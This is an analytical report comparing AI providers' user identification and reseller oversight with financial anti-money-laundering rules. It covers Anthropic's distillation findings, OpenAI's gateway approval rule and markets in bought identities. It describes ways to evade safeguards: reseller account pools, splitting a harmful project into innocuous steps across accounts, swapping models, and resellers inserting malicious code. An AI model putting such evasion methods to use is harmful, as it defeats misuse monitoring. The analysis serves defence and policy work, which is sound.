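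The user figures probably overstate the number of people. The founder gave the first figure six days after launch. Huxiu, which republished the article from a WeChat account, gives no source for the second. A new wallet costs nothing and signing up earned free points, so one person may have registered many times. The count rose by 1.7 million in the first week and by roughly 300,000 in the next two months, which looks like the end of a promotion.

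The traffic figure supports the same conclusion. Spread over 2 million users, 18.69 billion tokens comes to about 9,300 each on the busiest day, or some 7,000 words. But a programmer who uses an AI coding agent can easily use a million tokens a day. Fewer than 19,000 such users, or less than 1% of the registered total, would account for all the traffic. The founder also said he was subsidising at least 10 billion tokens a day, so more than half of the peak traffic may have been free. Huxiu does not break down the traffic by model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it reached American frontier models. The figures suggest that thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands, used the service heavily. They may have come for the price, or because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell where they live, rather than for anonymity.

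The gateway has each user's wallet address and can read the requests. OpenAI may see only the gateway as its customer, although Huxiu notes that a gateway can attach an identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning their names. A wallet address could serve as the identifier. It is a stable pseudonym, like the one in *Personhood Credentials*, but that scheme limits each person to one credential, whereas a banned user can return with a new wallet in minutes.

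OpenAI has required gateways to get its approval since 20 November 2026. Huxiu argued that the requirement to investigate violations would force this gateway to change fundamentally or drop GPT.

### How well crypto identity rules have worked

Governments have tried to link crypto payments to names by regulating the companies that handle them. In 2018 and 2019 the Financial Action Task Force extended its standards to crypto exchanges and similar businesses. These businesses must identify their customers and, under the "Travel Rule", send information about the sender and the recipient with each transfer. The EU wrote the Travel Rule into law in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1113* (2023).

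Suppose Maria buys $50 of stablecoin on an exchange that has seen her passport, and sends it to a gateway that has an account at another exchange. The first exchange must pass her details to the second, which then knows who paid. The AI company doesn't, and neither does the gateway unless its exchange tells it. If the gateway keeps its own wallet, no second exchange receives Maria's details, but an investigator could still trace the payment on the public ledger back to the first exchange and request her name. A careless crypto user may therefore be easier to trace than someone who paid cash for a prepaid card.

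From July 2027, the EU will ban crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that help to hide transactions, including through coins designed for privacy. Anyone who already has an anonymous account will have to go through customer due diligence before using it again. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, wallet providers and smaller exchanges expect to have to change what they offer. The ban applies to companies that hold accounts for customers, so it does not cover people who keep their own keys.

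Evidence of compliance with the Travel Rule is poor. FATF (2026) surveyed its worldwide network and found that 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered the question had passed Travel Rule laws, or 83%, up from 73% a year earlier. The 109 exclude countries that have banned crypto businesses or not decided what to do about them, as well as 58 that did not answer the survey. The 91 are 44% of the network's 205 members. Of the 91, 55 (60%) had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action on the rule, though FATF's summary describes this share as "almost half". Only 36 of the 205 members reported both passing the rule and acting on it.

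These are also governments' own answers, which FATF did not verify. Its formal assessments are less favorable, with 43 of 149 jurisdictions fully or mostly meeting the requirement that includes the Travel Rule. Some assessments may predate recent laws, so actual compliance probably lies between the self-reported and assessed levels. Overall, 51 jurisdictions were "largely compliant" with the crypto standard, and one was fully compliant.

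FATF reports that some exchanges in weakly supervised countries relax their identity checks and use the savings to offer better prices. Others pose as ordinary retail customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then process far more money than such customers would. An AI company faces the same problem when a gateway buys access through what looks like a normal account, and high volume is an obvious clue in both cases.

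Anti-money-laundering rules do not cover transfers between wallets that no company runs, because nobody in the transaction has a duty to identify anyone. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of these transfers, 58 rated it high. FATF could not say how large this activity is, because the estimates from companies that measure it differ too much, and only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect data on it.

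Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens in any wallet, so the authorities can act without knowing the owner's name. One issuer froze more than $29 million held by a Cambodian financial group that had laundered at least $4 billion. The freeze stopped that money, but the group then launched its own stablecoin, which it advertised as impossible to freeze.

### What a payment rule can do for AI access

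An AI company can learn a lot about its customers from their payments. It can reject cards from countries it does not serve, group accounts that share a card, and make sure that investigators have a bank to contact. It can enforce these rules at its own checkout, without asking customers for documents or relying on what they say about themselves.

Payment data may be most useful for deciding which customers to ask for more identification. A company could let customers pay with any card up to a modest monthly amount, request a name match above it, and ask for a passport when the volume or content of their requests raises concern. This would spare most of the 4,995 honest prepaid customers in the earlier example from further checks.

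A payment rule cannot establish who is using the model. A cardholder may be paying for her son's homework help or her employer's software. People who use ChatGPT without signing in do not pay, and neither does someone who uses a stolen account. The rule has the least effect on the users of a gateway, which resells access to models. A gateway could buy API credit with a corporate card from a bank that has checked the gateway's owners, pass every test the AI company applies, and then accept crypto from its own users without asking their names.

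## Resellers and who must identify the end user

Banks have long dealt with middlemen like the gateway that passes every check as a customer but asks its own users for no identification. Cards, cash transfers and foreign payments all reach people through other businesses, so regulators have had to decide when a company is responsible for customers it never meets.

### Issuers, programme managers and shops

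Several companies share the work of providing an American prepaid card, and each could assume that another had asked for the buyer's name. The prepaid rule prevents this by making one of them, the provider, answerable to FinCEN. If the companies do not pick a provider, FinCEN looks at which one controls the programme, for example by setting its terms or choosing the other companies.

A shop that sells prepaid cards usually has no anti-money-laundering duties. It takes them on if it sells non-exempt cards that work before anyone has verified the holder, or if it sells one person more than $10,000 of prepaid value in a day and has no policy to prevent such sales. It must then collect identification, report suspicious activity and run its own anti-money-laundering programme. Most shops can avoid these duties by selling only exempt cards, which leaves the checks to the companies that run the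 card systems.

A bank that issues a prepaid card remains responsible for identifying the holder even if another company, such as a programme manager, does the checks. In guidance from March 2016, the banking regulators treat the programme manager as the bank's agent and advise banks to insist on contracts that give them immediate access to the identity records the manager collects and the right to audit its work. With such a contract, the bank can find out who holds a card if the police ask, even if it has never met the customer.

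### Money-transfer firms and their agents

A money-transfer firm may take customers' cash through an agent, such as a grocer. American law gives the agent its own anti-money-laundering duties, including checking an identity document when a customer sends $3,000 or more. The firm must keep a list of its agents, update it every year, and record the months in which each agent handled more than $100,000. In March 2016 FinCEN reminded firms that they must also know who owns their agents and monitor how the agents behave. The firm and agent can divide the work by contract, but both remain legally responsible. EU law makes a payment firm fully liable for what its agents do.

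The firm can also see patterns that its agents can't. If someone splits $9,000 equally among five shops, each shop sees $1,800 and has no reason to ask for a document, but the firm sees five transfers on the same day, perhaps to the same recipient.

Western Union received complaints from fraud victims and could count them by agent, but it did not act on this information. In January 2017 the company admitted that it had wilfully failed to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and had aided wire fraud, and it forfeited $586 million. According to the US Justice Department, fraudsters posed as relatives in trouble or promised prizes, and told their victims to send money through Western Union. Some agents paid out the money in return for a share. In 2004 the company's security department had proposed, in effect, to suspend any agent that paid out 15 fraudulent transfers within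 120 days. The company did not adopt the proposal, which the Justice Department calculated would have led to action against more than 2,000 agents by 2012.

The settlement made Western Union do much of what its security staff had wanted. An order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, required it to vet its agents, suspend or drop those involved in fraud, block transfers to people named in fraud complaints, and submit to an independent auditor for three years. The Justice Department used the forfeited money to repay victims. The penalty also changed the company's incentives. Previously, it had earned a fee on every fraudulent transfer, so suspending a busy agent cost it money.

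### The customer's customer

Correspondent banks are further from the end customer. A small bank in Fiji with no office in New York may hold an account at a large American bank, its correspondent, and use that account to make dollar payments for its customers. The American bank sees the names on each payment order but has never met the sender.

American law requires the correspondent to assess the foreign bank's business, its record on money laundering and how well its home country supervises it. The correspondent must refuse accounts to shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere. For some riskier banks, it must also find out whether they pass on payments for other banks.

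The FATF confirmed in 2016 guidance that a correspondent bank does not have to identify every customer of the foreign bank it serves. It should ask the foreign bank about any payment that looks unusual. The FATF expects more when the foreign bank's customers can use the correspondent account directly, for instance by writing cheques on it. The correspondent must satisfy itself that the foreign bank has checked those customers and can supply their details on request. This arrangement is the closest match to an AI gateway, whose users write their own prompts to another company's model.

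These duties can lead companies to turn away honest customers. The Bank for International Settlements counted about a fifth fewer active correspondent banks in 2018 than in 2011. Mergers and thin profits explain part of the fall, but banks also decided that some foreign clients earned them too little to justify the checks. An AI company might likewise find it cheaper to refuse a small gateway than to investigate it.

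### Anthropic's distillation report

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI labs of getting access through resellers and using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

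| Lab | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude | Evidence specific to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, agents that use tools or computers | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
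| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

Metadata is the technical information that accompanies a request. Anthropic did not publish which metadata fields it used. It also compared internet addresses, and other AI companies told it they had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

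The labs got access through commercial resellers that ran large pools of accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

The individual prompts could look harmless. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, as any office worker might. The company became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces worked examples that another model can learn from.

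Outsiders cannot check the attribution, because Anthropic published no account records. The company also had a policy interest, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for them. But it describes several independent kinds of evidence, and the matches with named employees would be strange to invent. Anthropic reported the total number of exchanges but did not measure their effect on the labs' models. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

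### Why limits per account caught so little

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but even if they all took place within one month, the average account would have made about 22 exchanges a day, which a programmer using a coding agent can easily exceed in a morning.

The average number of exchanges per account varied by lab. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 each, or five times the overall average. A strict limit might have hindered Moonshot, though some of its accounts presumably belonged to large businesses that would have been exempt. The remaining accounts averaged roughly 570 exchanges, and those that also carried other customers' requests handled more traffic in total.

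If each account can make at most *c* exchanges, a lab that wants *N* exchanges needs *N/c* accounts. With a limit of 1,000, making 16 million exchanges would take 16,000 accounts, fewer than the three labs had. A limit of 100 would require 160,000 accounts, but it would also cut off many ordinary customers.

Linking accounts makes a limit far more effective, even when the links are incomplete. Suppose Anthropic had sorted the 24,000 accounts only into groups of 40, without noticing that the groups belonged together. Each group would have made about 26,800 exchanges. A limit of 5,000 exchanges per group would have blocked more than 80% of the traffic, while the same limit per account would have blocked almost none.

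Shared payment methods are useful for linking a reseller's accounts because they are expensive to avoid. A reseller with 20,000 accounts needs 20,000 cards to use a separate one for each. If it uses each card for ten accounts, it needs only 2,000, but the provider can then group the accounts by card.

Anthropic responded by building tools to detect coordinated accounts and sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which the fraudsters had exploited most. Discounts and free credit make these accounts cheaper to run, so an account opened under a false student or start-up identity is worth more to a reseller than an ordinary one.

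### Who buys from unofficial resellers

In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab describes a market much broader than the three labs. The buyers include professors, students, technology workers, independent developers and hobbyists. Some companies use resellers for internal work, and smaller traders buy access wholesale to sell to individuals. In April 2026, the White House warned that Chinese entities were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" for distillation. Qian thinks the White House and Anthropic both mistook part of an ordinary grey market for something the labs had designed.

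Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of this market. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of one Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. This is one person's count in a district full of universities and technology firms, but it suggests that the sellers feel little need to hide. The Chinese government requires AI services to register, but according to Qian it rarely punishes small resellers that don't.

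Chinese buyers who get past Anthropic's location block still cannot easily pay, because they need a foreign card. A reseller takes yuan through an ordinary Chinese payment app and forwards the customer's requests from an account abroad, so to Anthropic they look like requests from that account.

Resellers often charge less than the model makers. Qian found that they usually charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for what Anthropic sells for a dollar. But Huxiu reports that one large, openly run gateway charges the model makers' prices plus a 5.5% fee when customers add credit.

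### How resellers undercut the official price

Part of the discount comes from accounts that cost the reseller less than the official rate. Besides free credit, resellers use other people's spare allowances, discounts meant for companies or universities, and monthly subscriptions shared among strangers. In a hypothetical example, a $200 subscription covers a month of work that would cost $1,000 through the API. A reseller that splits it among five people at $50 each makes $50 in profit, and each customer pays a quarter of the official price. Anthropic sees the five customers as one subscriber who seems to be active at all hours.

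Some accounts cost the reseller almost nothing because somebody opened them with stolen cards. Qian could not establish how common this is. Most resellers buy accounts from specialist suppliers, who may pay nominees to pass an identity check.

A reseller can also cheat customers by sending their requests for an expensive model to a cheaper one and relabeling the answers. Customers may not notice until they give the model a difficult task. The reseller can overstate the number of tokens used as well.

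The third source of income is the customers' data. The reseller has a copy of every prompt and answer, including long sessions in which a programmer corrects an AI agent's work until it is right, and these are valuable for training another model. Some Chinese developers told Qian that resellers offer cheap access mainly to attract customers and make their profit from the logs, but she could not verify who sells them or to whom. If this is true, a lab could distil Claude by buying logs, without opening an account or sending a request, and identity checks on Anthropic's customers would not reveal it.

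Resellers may put customers' computers and money at risk, as well as their privacy. Huxiu describes a security study, *Your Agent Is Mine*, that tested 28 paid resellers and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into the answers, 17 went after decoy cloud credentials, and one stole cryptocurrency. These make up at most about 6% of the services tested, but a programmer whose AI agent can run commands on a work computer takes a serious risk by using any such service.

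### What the buyers received

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and the University of Waterloo, tested whether such resellers deliver the models they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* uses the term "shadow API" for a service that uses its own credentials to sell access to frontier models in restricted regions and doesn't document where it gets that access. They excluded cloud platforms, gateways that disclose their suppliers, and software that forwards requests with the user's own key.

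The researchers began with published research code from two AI conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model's API, 21 used a shadow API. By searching for the same web addresses elsewhere, they found 17 services in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four of the services have since closed.

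The researchers then bought access to eight models from each of three popular services and sent the same standard test questions to those services and to the official APIs. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of the questions correctly through the official API and about 37% through the shadow services. On safety tests, the shadow services' harmfulness scores were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high.

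To find out which model was answering, the study used fingerprinting, which compares a model's replies to carefully chosen questions with the typical replies of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the test, and another three differed substantially from the official model. Fingerprinting is probabilistic, so a match with a cheaper model is evidence of a swap, not proof. Throttling or altered settings can also make the right model perform badly.

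The researchers audited only three of the 17 services, although Qian's article gives the impression that they audited all of them. Their findings are solid for those three but are weak evidence about the rest of the market. The researchers also tested only models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so the results do not show how often a Chinese customer who pays for Claude gets Claude. Still, some people who evade American identity checks probably end up with a weaker model, so a reseller's customer count probably overstates how many reach a frontier model.

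### What a provider can see behind a reseller

Qian argues that identity checks fail when access is resold because the AI company sees only the reseller. A harmful request arrives from the reseller's internet address. If the company closes the account, the reseller can be operating again within hours. A terrorist could use the same route as a programmer whom Anthropic excludes only because he lives in China.

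Anthropic nevertheless identified three labs, and some individual researchers, behind resellers of this kind. This depended on millions of requests and on metadata that the labs had failed to clean. Someone who asked twenty dangerous questions through the same network would not have left that much evidence.

Qian also writes that the reseller, rather than the American company, controls how the model is run, but that is true only when the reseller substitutes a different model. If a request reaches Claude, Anthropic runs the model, receives the full text and can refuse to answer. Its safeguards against dangerous questions work the same way whether or not it knows who is asking.

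A reseller does the most damage to safeguards that depend on a user's history. Suppose 1,000 users each send 200 requests, and the reseller spreads them evenly over 100 accounts. Each account then carries 2,000 requests, about two from each user. If one user has split a harmful project into 200 innocent-looking steps, each account carries only about two of them, while the reseller has all 200 under one login. Anthropic might still link the steps by their content, as it did with the labs' prompts, but that is much harder when the steps do not resemble each other.

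The provider could also find the reseller's accounts by buying access from it. Anthropic's staff, for example, could send an unusual phrase through the reseller and search the company's logs for it. Each purchase would expose one account, or a few, out of perhaps thousands, and the reseller would replace them. But the company could then look for other accounts that share a card or a connection with those it had found.

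Qian is therefore mostly right about exclusion and tracing. A reseller's customers include people Anthropic would have turned away, and Anthropic can seldom name them. Linking is harder but possible when the volume is large, so it works better against distillation than against a lone attacker.

### OpenAI's approval rule

OpenAI has made some resellers responsible for their users. Its business terms already forbade customers to resell or lease access to their accounts. Since 20 November 2026, its *Usage policies* (2026) have required anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, to get the company's prior review and approval. An application does not need approval merely because it uses a model to power features.

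Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications for approval, then switched to monitoring them for violations. The new rule requires approval again, but for a much smaller group.

The policy does not list what an approved gateway must do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) summarises the company's announcement, which requires gateways to apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with what they find and coordinate enforcement across services. According to Huxiu, the last condition means that a user banned by one gateway should not be able to move to another.

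Matching safeguards matter because only some of OpenAI's protections come with the model. A model sold through a gateway is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but the gateway has to supply its own systems around the model, such as monitoring, key management and human review.

The difficult cases will be services that fall between a gateway and an application. The exemption clearly covers a travel website that uses GPT to suggest hotels, but not a service that offers a choice of models through a single key. A chat application under its own brand is harder to classify. It may let people ask anything they like, which gives them nearly everything a gateway would, yet its owner can claim that the model only powers a feature. OpenAI will have to judge by how people use the service, much as FinCEN looks at who really controls a card programme.

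### Identifiers without names

OpenAI can tell a gateway's users apart by a code it calls a safety identifier, which stays the same for each user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to make this code by hashing a username or email address, which turns the text into a string that nobody can feasibly convert back.

The identifier lets OpenAI block one user instead of a whole business. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access. If the organisation uses identifiers, OpenAI can block the offending user instead, but it currently has no way to unblock them. OpenAI has a similar rule for suspicious activity with its cyber models. If an organisation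 does not use identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off all of its access. If it does, OpenAI may temporarily cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings.

An honest gateway has a strong incentive to send end-user identifiers, because without them one reckless customer could shut down its business. OpenAI's developer guides recommend identifiers but don't require them, and its usage policies don't mention them. OpenAI could still require them as a condition of approving a particular gateway.

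Other companies accept similar codes. Vercel, a web-hosting company, also runs a gateway, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how customers can pass these codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

OpenAI cannot read a name from the identifier, but it may still be able to identify some users. If a gateway hashes email addresses with a standard function and adds nothing to them, OpenAI could hash the addresses of its own account holders and look for matches. The pseudonym in *Personhood Credentials* avoids this problem because the user's phone calculates it from a secret number. A gateway can also avoid the problem by hashing a random internal number instead of an address.

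But random numbers make it harder to ban someone across gateways. If two gateways hash the same email address in the same way, the hashes match, and OpenAI can recognise a banned user at the second gateway. If each gateway assigns its own random number, the user looks new at the second. OpenAI would then have to ask the gateways to share information about banned users, and the gateways would need to know more about those users than a random number.

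A banned user can also open another account at the same gateway. OpenAI tells developers to prevent this but does not specify how, so how well the identifier works depends on the gateway's sign-up process. If a gateway asks for a phone number, the identifier links a person's accounts about as well as a phone number does. For people who are not logged in, OpenAI suggests using a session number, which links almost nothing because they can start a new session at any time.

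The gateway itself might lie by giving one heavy user fifty identifiers to make their traffic less conspicuous, and OpenAI would have no documents to check the identifiers against. An auditor could look at the gateway's billing records, since the heavy user presumably pays one bill.

### How the rule compares with agent oversight

OpenAI's position now resembles that of a money-transfer firm whose agents are the gateways. OpenAI approves gateways in advance, sets the standards they must meet and can close those that fail to meet them.

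| | Money-transfer firm | Correspondent bank | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middleman | Agent, often a shop | Foreign bank | Approved gateway |
| What the company sees of the end customer | Names of sender and recipient | Names on payment orders | Prompts, and perhaps a pseudonym |
| Where the duty to oversee comes from | Law | Law | OpenAI's own policy |
| Who can punish poor oversight | Regulators and prosecutors | Regulators and prosecutors | Nobody specifically |

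The greatest difference is that no authority supervises how OpenAI oversees its resellers. Western Union also had internal standards, and its staff had worked out a sensible threshold for suspending agents, but it took a criminal case to make the company act. If OpenAI approved a careless but lucrative gateway and then ignored complaints about the gateway's users, it would ordinarily break no law on customer identification.

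Resellers that draw on pools of cheap or stolen accounts take business from OpenAI, so it has a commercial interest in acting against them. Huxiu argues that this was a large part of the motive, and that OpenAI prefers approving gateways to banning them because they reach customers it cannot serve and can watch for distillation on its behalf. That is speculation, but OpenAI does have a conflict of interest, because an approved gateway pays it for everything the gateway's users do, just as Western Union earned fees from its busiest agents.

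The penalty works best on gateways that want to stay in business openly. OpenAI can enforce its conditions against a gateway with registered owners, staff and thousands of customers because the gateway would lose a great deal if OpenAI withdrew approval. An unofficial reseller had no permission before 20 November and still has none. OpenAI can close its accounts, as it could before, but the reseller can get more.

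Approval could still make unofficial resellers easier to recognise. OpenAI's terms already forbade reselling, but its usage policies did not require gateways to be reviewed. Now OpenAI will know which gateways it has approved, and it can treat any other service that gives direct access as a breach without showing that anyone misused a model. Money-transfer law works similarly in the United States, where it is a crime to run an unregistered money-transmitting business. Prosecutors need to prove that the firm moved money without registering, which is usually easier than proving where the money came from.

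OpenAI's rule also has no equivalent of the record-keeping duties in finance, where an agent must keep identification for larger transfers and a bank can require a programme manager to hand over a cardholder's details. The published conditions do not require gateways to know their users' names or give them to OpenAI, so a gateway investigating a suspected cyberattack may find only a username and an internet address. The rule is mainly a tool for linking and excluding users, unless OpenAI adds identification to the terms of individual approvals.

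### What Anthropic and the cloud platforms require

Anthropic relies more on prohibition. Its commercial terms let customers build products on Claude but forbid them to resell the service without its approval. It also refuses to serve any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions. Qian points out that this rule, introduced in September 2025, closed a loophole for Chinese firms with foreign subsidiaries. To apply the rule, Anthropic needs to know who owns its customers, but a company that buys API credit with a corporate card does not have to prove who owns it, as it would to a bank. Anthropic can investigate an account that looks suspicious, but otherwise it depends on the customer's honesty.

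The large cloud companies resell frontier models with the makers' permission, so they are AI's closest equivalent to well-regulated agents. They have a billing relationship with each business customer and usually have much more experience with fraud than a new gateway. In late 2025 Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several makers, required first-time users of Anthropic's models to describe their company, its intended users and what it planned to do. AWS passed the answers on to Anthropic. Microsoft required customers to apply before it would relax its content filters or abuse monitoring on OpenAI's models. Neither requirement identifies the customer's own users.

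Cloud providers' standard agreements generally prohibit resale, and authorised partners sell under separate contracts. OpenAI's new rule applies to any service that gives third parties direct access, so it is broad enough to cover a gateway that gets GPT from Microsoft. But OpenAI would find such a gateway harder to detect, because Microsoft holds the account and the payment records. Anthropic found resellers' accounts on cloud platforms as well as on its own API, which is presumably why it included cloud companies when it began sharing technical indicators.

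## Borrowed, bought and stolen identities

An identity check can work as intended and still leave the real user unknown. Someone can show a genuine identity card and then hand the account to a stranger. An agent can register a genuine company for a client whose name appears nowhere. A thief can use a customer's API key, and the provider's records will show the customer as the user. Resellers that run thousands of accounts need a steady supply of such identities. Financial firms have dealt with the trade in them for much longer than AI providers have.

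### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account, own property and sign contracts. Most are lawful, and many simply hold shares in other companies. Specialist firms called corporate service providers set them up within hours or days, for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The Financial Action Task Force's standard requires that the authorities be able to find out who really owns such a company. In practice, they have depended on the provider keeping a copy of the client's identity document, because few company registries recorded the real owner.

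Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether providers did this. Around 2010 and 2011 they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, posing as 21 fictitious consultants. Each consultant said he wanted to set up a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would need.

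The researchers varied the emails and assigned them to providers at random. The placebo email, used for comparison, came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In other versions, the consultant worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country, or worked from Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities and held a nationality that providers might associate with terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rule, and some added the threat of penalties.

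Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no documents at all. One told a customer with the terrorism profile that it could register the company anonymously "for an extra $25".

The 48% reflects a strict standard, because the researchers accepted only a certified or notarised copy of a passport and counted an ordinary scan as a failure. American banks, by contrast, may accept a plain photocopy from an owner who does not appear in person. The 22% is more worrying, because those companies would have had no identity document to give investigators.

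About half of the emails in the international sample went unanswered, as did 77% of those in the American sample. To check whether silence was a polite way of refusing a suspicious customer, the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless message asking whether they were still in business, and more than 90% ignored that as well. Of all international enquiries, including unanswered ones, 8.4% brought an offer that required no documents. A customer would therefore need to approach about 12 providers to get such an offer, a number the researchers called the "Dodgy Shopping Count".

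| Customer's email | Providers to approach, international sample | Providers to approach, American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Signs of corruption | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Mentions the international rule | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Mentions penalties | 13.2 | 13.2 |

Company agents barely reacted to signs of corruption. Telling them about the rule made no difference, so ignorance of it was not the problem. The threat of penalties had a statistically significant effect only in the United States, where the email named the tax authority. Emails sent elsewhere named the Financial Action Task Force, which cannot fine company agents.

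Providers in tax havens checked customers' identities more reliably than those in developed countries. To get an anonymous company, a customer would have had to approach about 25 providers in tax havens but only 8 in developed countries, and no provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered one. The identification rule worked where somebody supervised the providers. Several countries that regulated them had nearly perfect records, whereas the United States did not license them at all.

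The researchers asked for offers but bought nothing, so some providers might have demanded a passport before completing the sale. Later publications from the same project used smaller samples. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) covered 1,264 firms in 182 countries. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues) covered 1,639 firms in 176 countries and again found less compliance in rich countries than in developing ones.

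The team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with 5,400 more enquiries, after a decade in which many governments had tightened their rules. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) saw no improvement in the first results and thought compliance might have got worse. These were preliminary findings for a conference, but they are consistent with the original experiment, in which providers who knew the rule behaved like those who did not.

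A shell company could pass a business check like OpenAI's even if the agent who registered the company does not know who is using the model.

### Money mules

A money mule lets criminals move money through his or her own bank account, usually for a share of the money. The bank's records are accurate, because it has seen a real passport and verified a real address. The FBI distinguishes mules who don't know they are helping criminals, perhaps because they answered a fake job advertisement, from those who ignore obvious warnings and those who take part knowingly.

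In the autumn of 2021, police forces working with Europol, the EU's police agency, identified 18,351 money mules and 324 recruiters. The next year's operation found 8,755 mules and 222 recruiters. The totals mostly reflect how hard the police looked, so the fall is weak evidence that muling declined. But in both years the police found dozens of mules for every recruiter, which suggests that a few organisers can supply a large number of accounts.

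Mules may nevertheless be the scarcest thing a fraudster needs. Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that criminals had far more stolen bank passwords than they could use. A bank can usually reverse a transfer, so a thief needs somebody to receive the money and pass it on in a form the bank cannot recover. A fraudster with 1,000 passwords and ten mules can rob only as many accounts as the mules can handle before their banks notice.

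Banks notice when a student's account that normally receives a few hundred pounds a month takes in £9,000 and is emptied the same afternoon. In Britain a money mule can also go to prison for up to 14 years, and a fraud marker on the person's record can make it hard to get a bank account, a loan or a phone contract for years. Even so, British banks and other firms reported nearly 40,000 suspected mule accounts in 2022.

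Someone who verifies an AI account for a stranger has much less to lose than a money mule, so almost nothing deters them. The company can close the account, but the person who verified it never wanted it. Prosecutors might have a case against that person if the stranger used the model for a serious crime, but most people in this position probably don't know that.

### Accounts verified for cash

In November 2026 journalists began to report on a market in Claude accounts that someone other than the buyer had verified. The Hong Kong news site HK01 found advertisements for accounts in the names of Indonesians, priced at 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $49 to $336) depending on the subscription. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, relays these figures and notes that the sellers would not guarantee that Anthropic would leave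 the accounts open.

Part of the price pays for the subscription. If the most expensive account came with a month of the $200 plan, about $136 was left for the identity and the seller's profit, compared with $29 if the cheapest came with a $20 plan. The advertisements are good evidence that people were offering such accounts, but they don't show how many accounts sold or whether the Indonesians were real people.

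The Indonesian outlet Tirto.id described a viral post on the Chinese social network RedNote. Its author claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra and offered villagers cash to go through the check in person, so that he could resell the accounts. Antipov found no independent confirmation that anyone had completed such a deal.

Similar posts circulated on X. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), an article on an Indonesian blog, compared two of them. One described a "Claude KYC" business that visited villages in western Indonesia and paid for verified accounts. According to the other, outsiders had registered poor villagers on a share-trading app that once gave each new user shares worth 100,000 rupiah (about $6), then sold the shares and paid the villagers in rice. The article noted that the posts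 did not prove a single operation, and that neither Anthropic nor the trading app nor the police had confirmed them. Public boasts about a business that depends on secrecy may also be advertisements or jokes.

The idea is plausible even if the motorcycle ride never happened. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to pass live checks, though she relies on informal conversations and desk research. She also cites the older case of Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises to give each person one digital identity. It led to a black market where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30.

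That market shows a limit of the pseudonymous credentials that privacy researchers have proposed for AI. A system can restrict each person to one credential, but it cannot stop them from selling it.

The sellers bear most of the risk. Qian warns that someone who has collected a villager's facial data and documents for an AI account can use them again to open fraudulent bank accounts or make fake videos. The villager may find out only when a lender or the police contact them.

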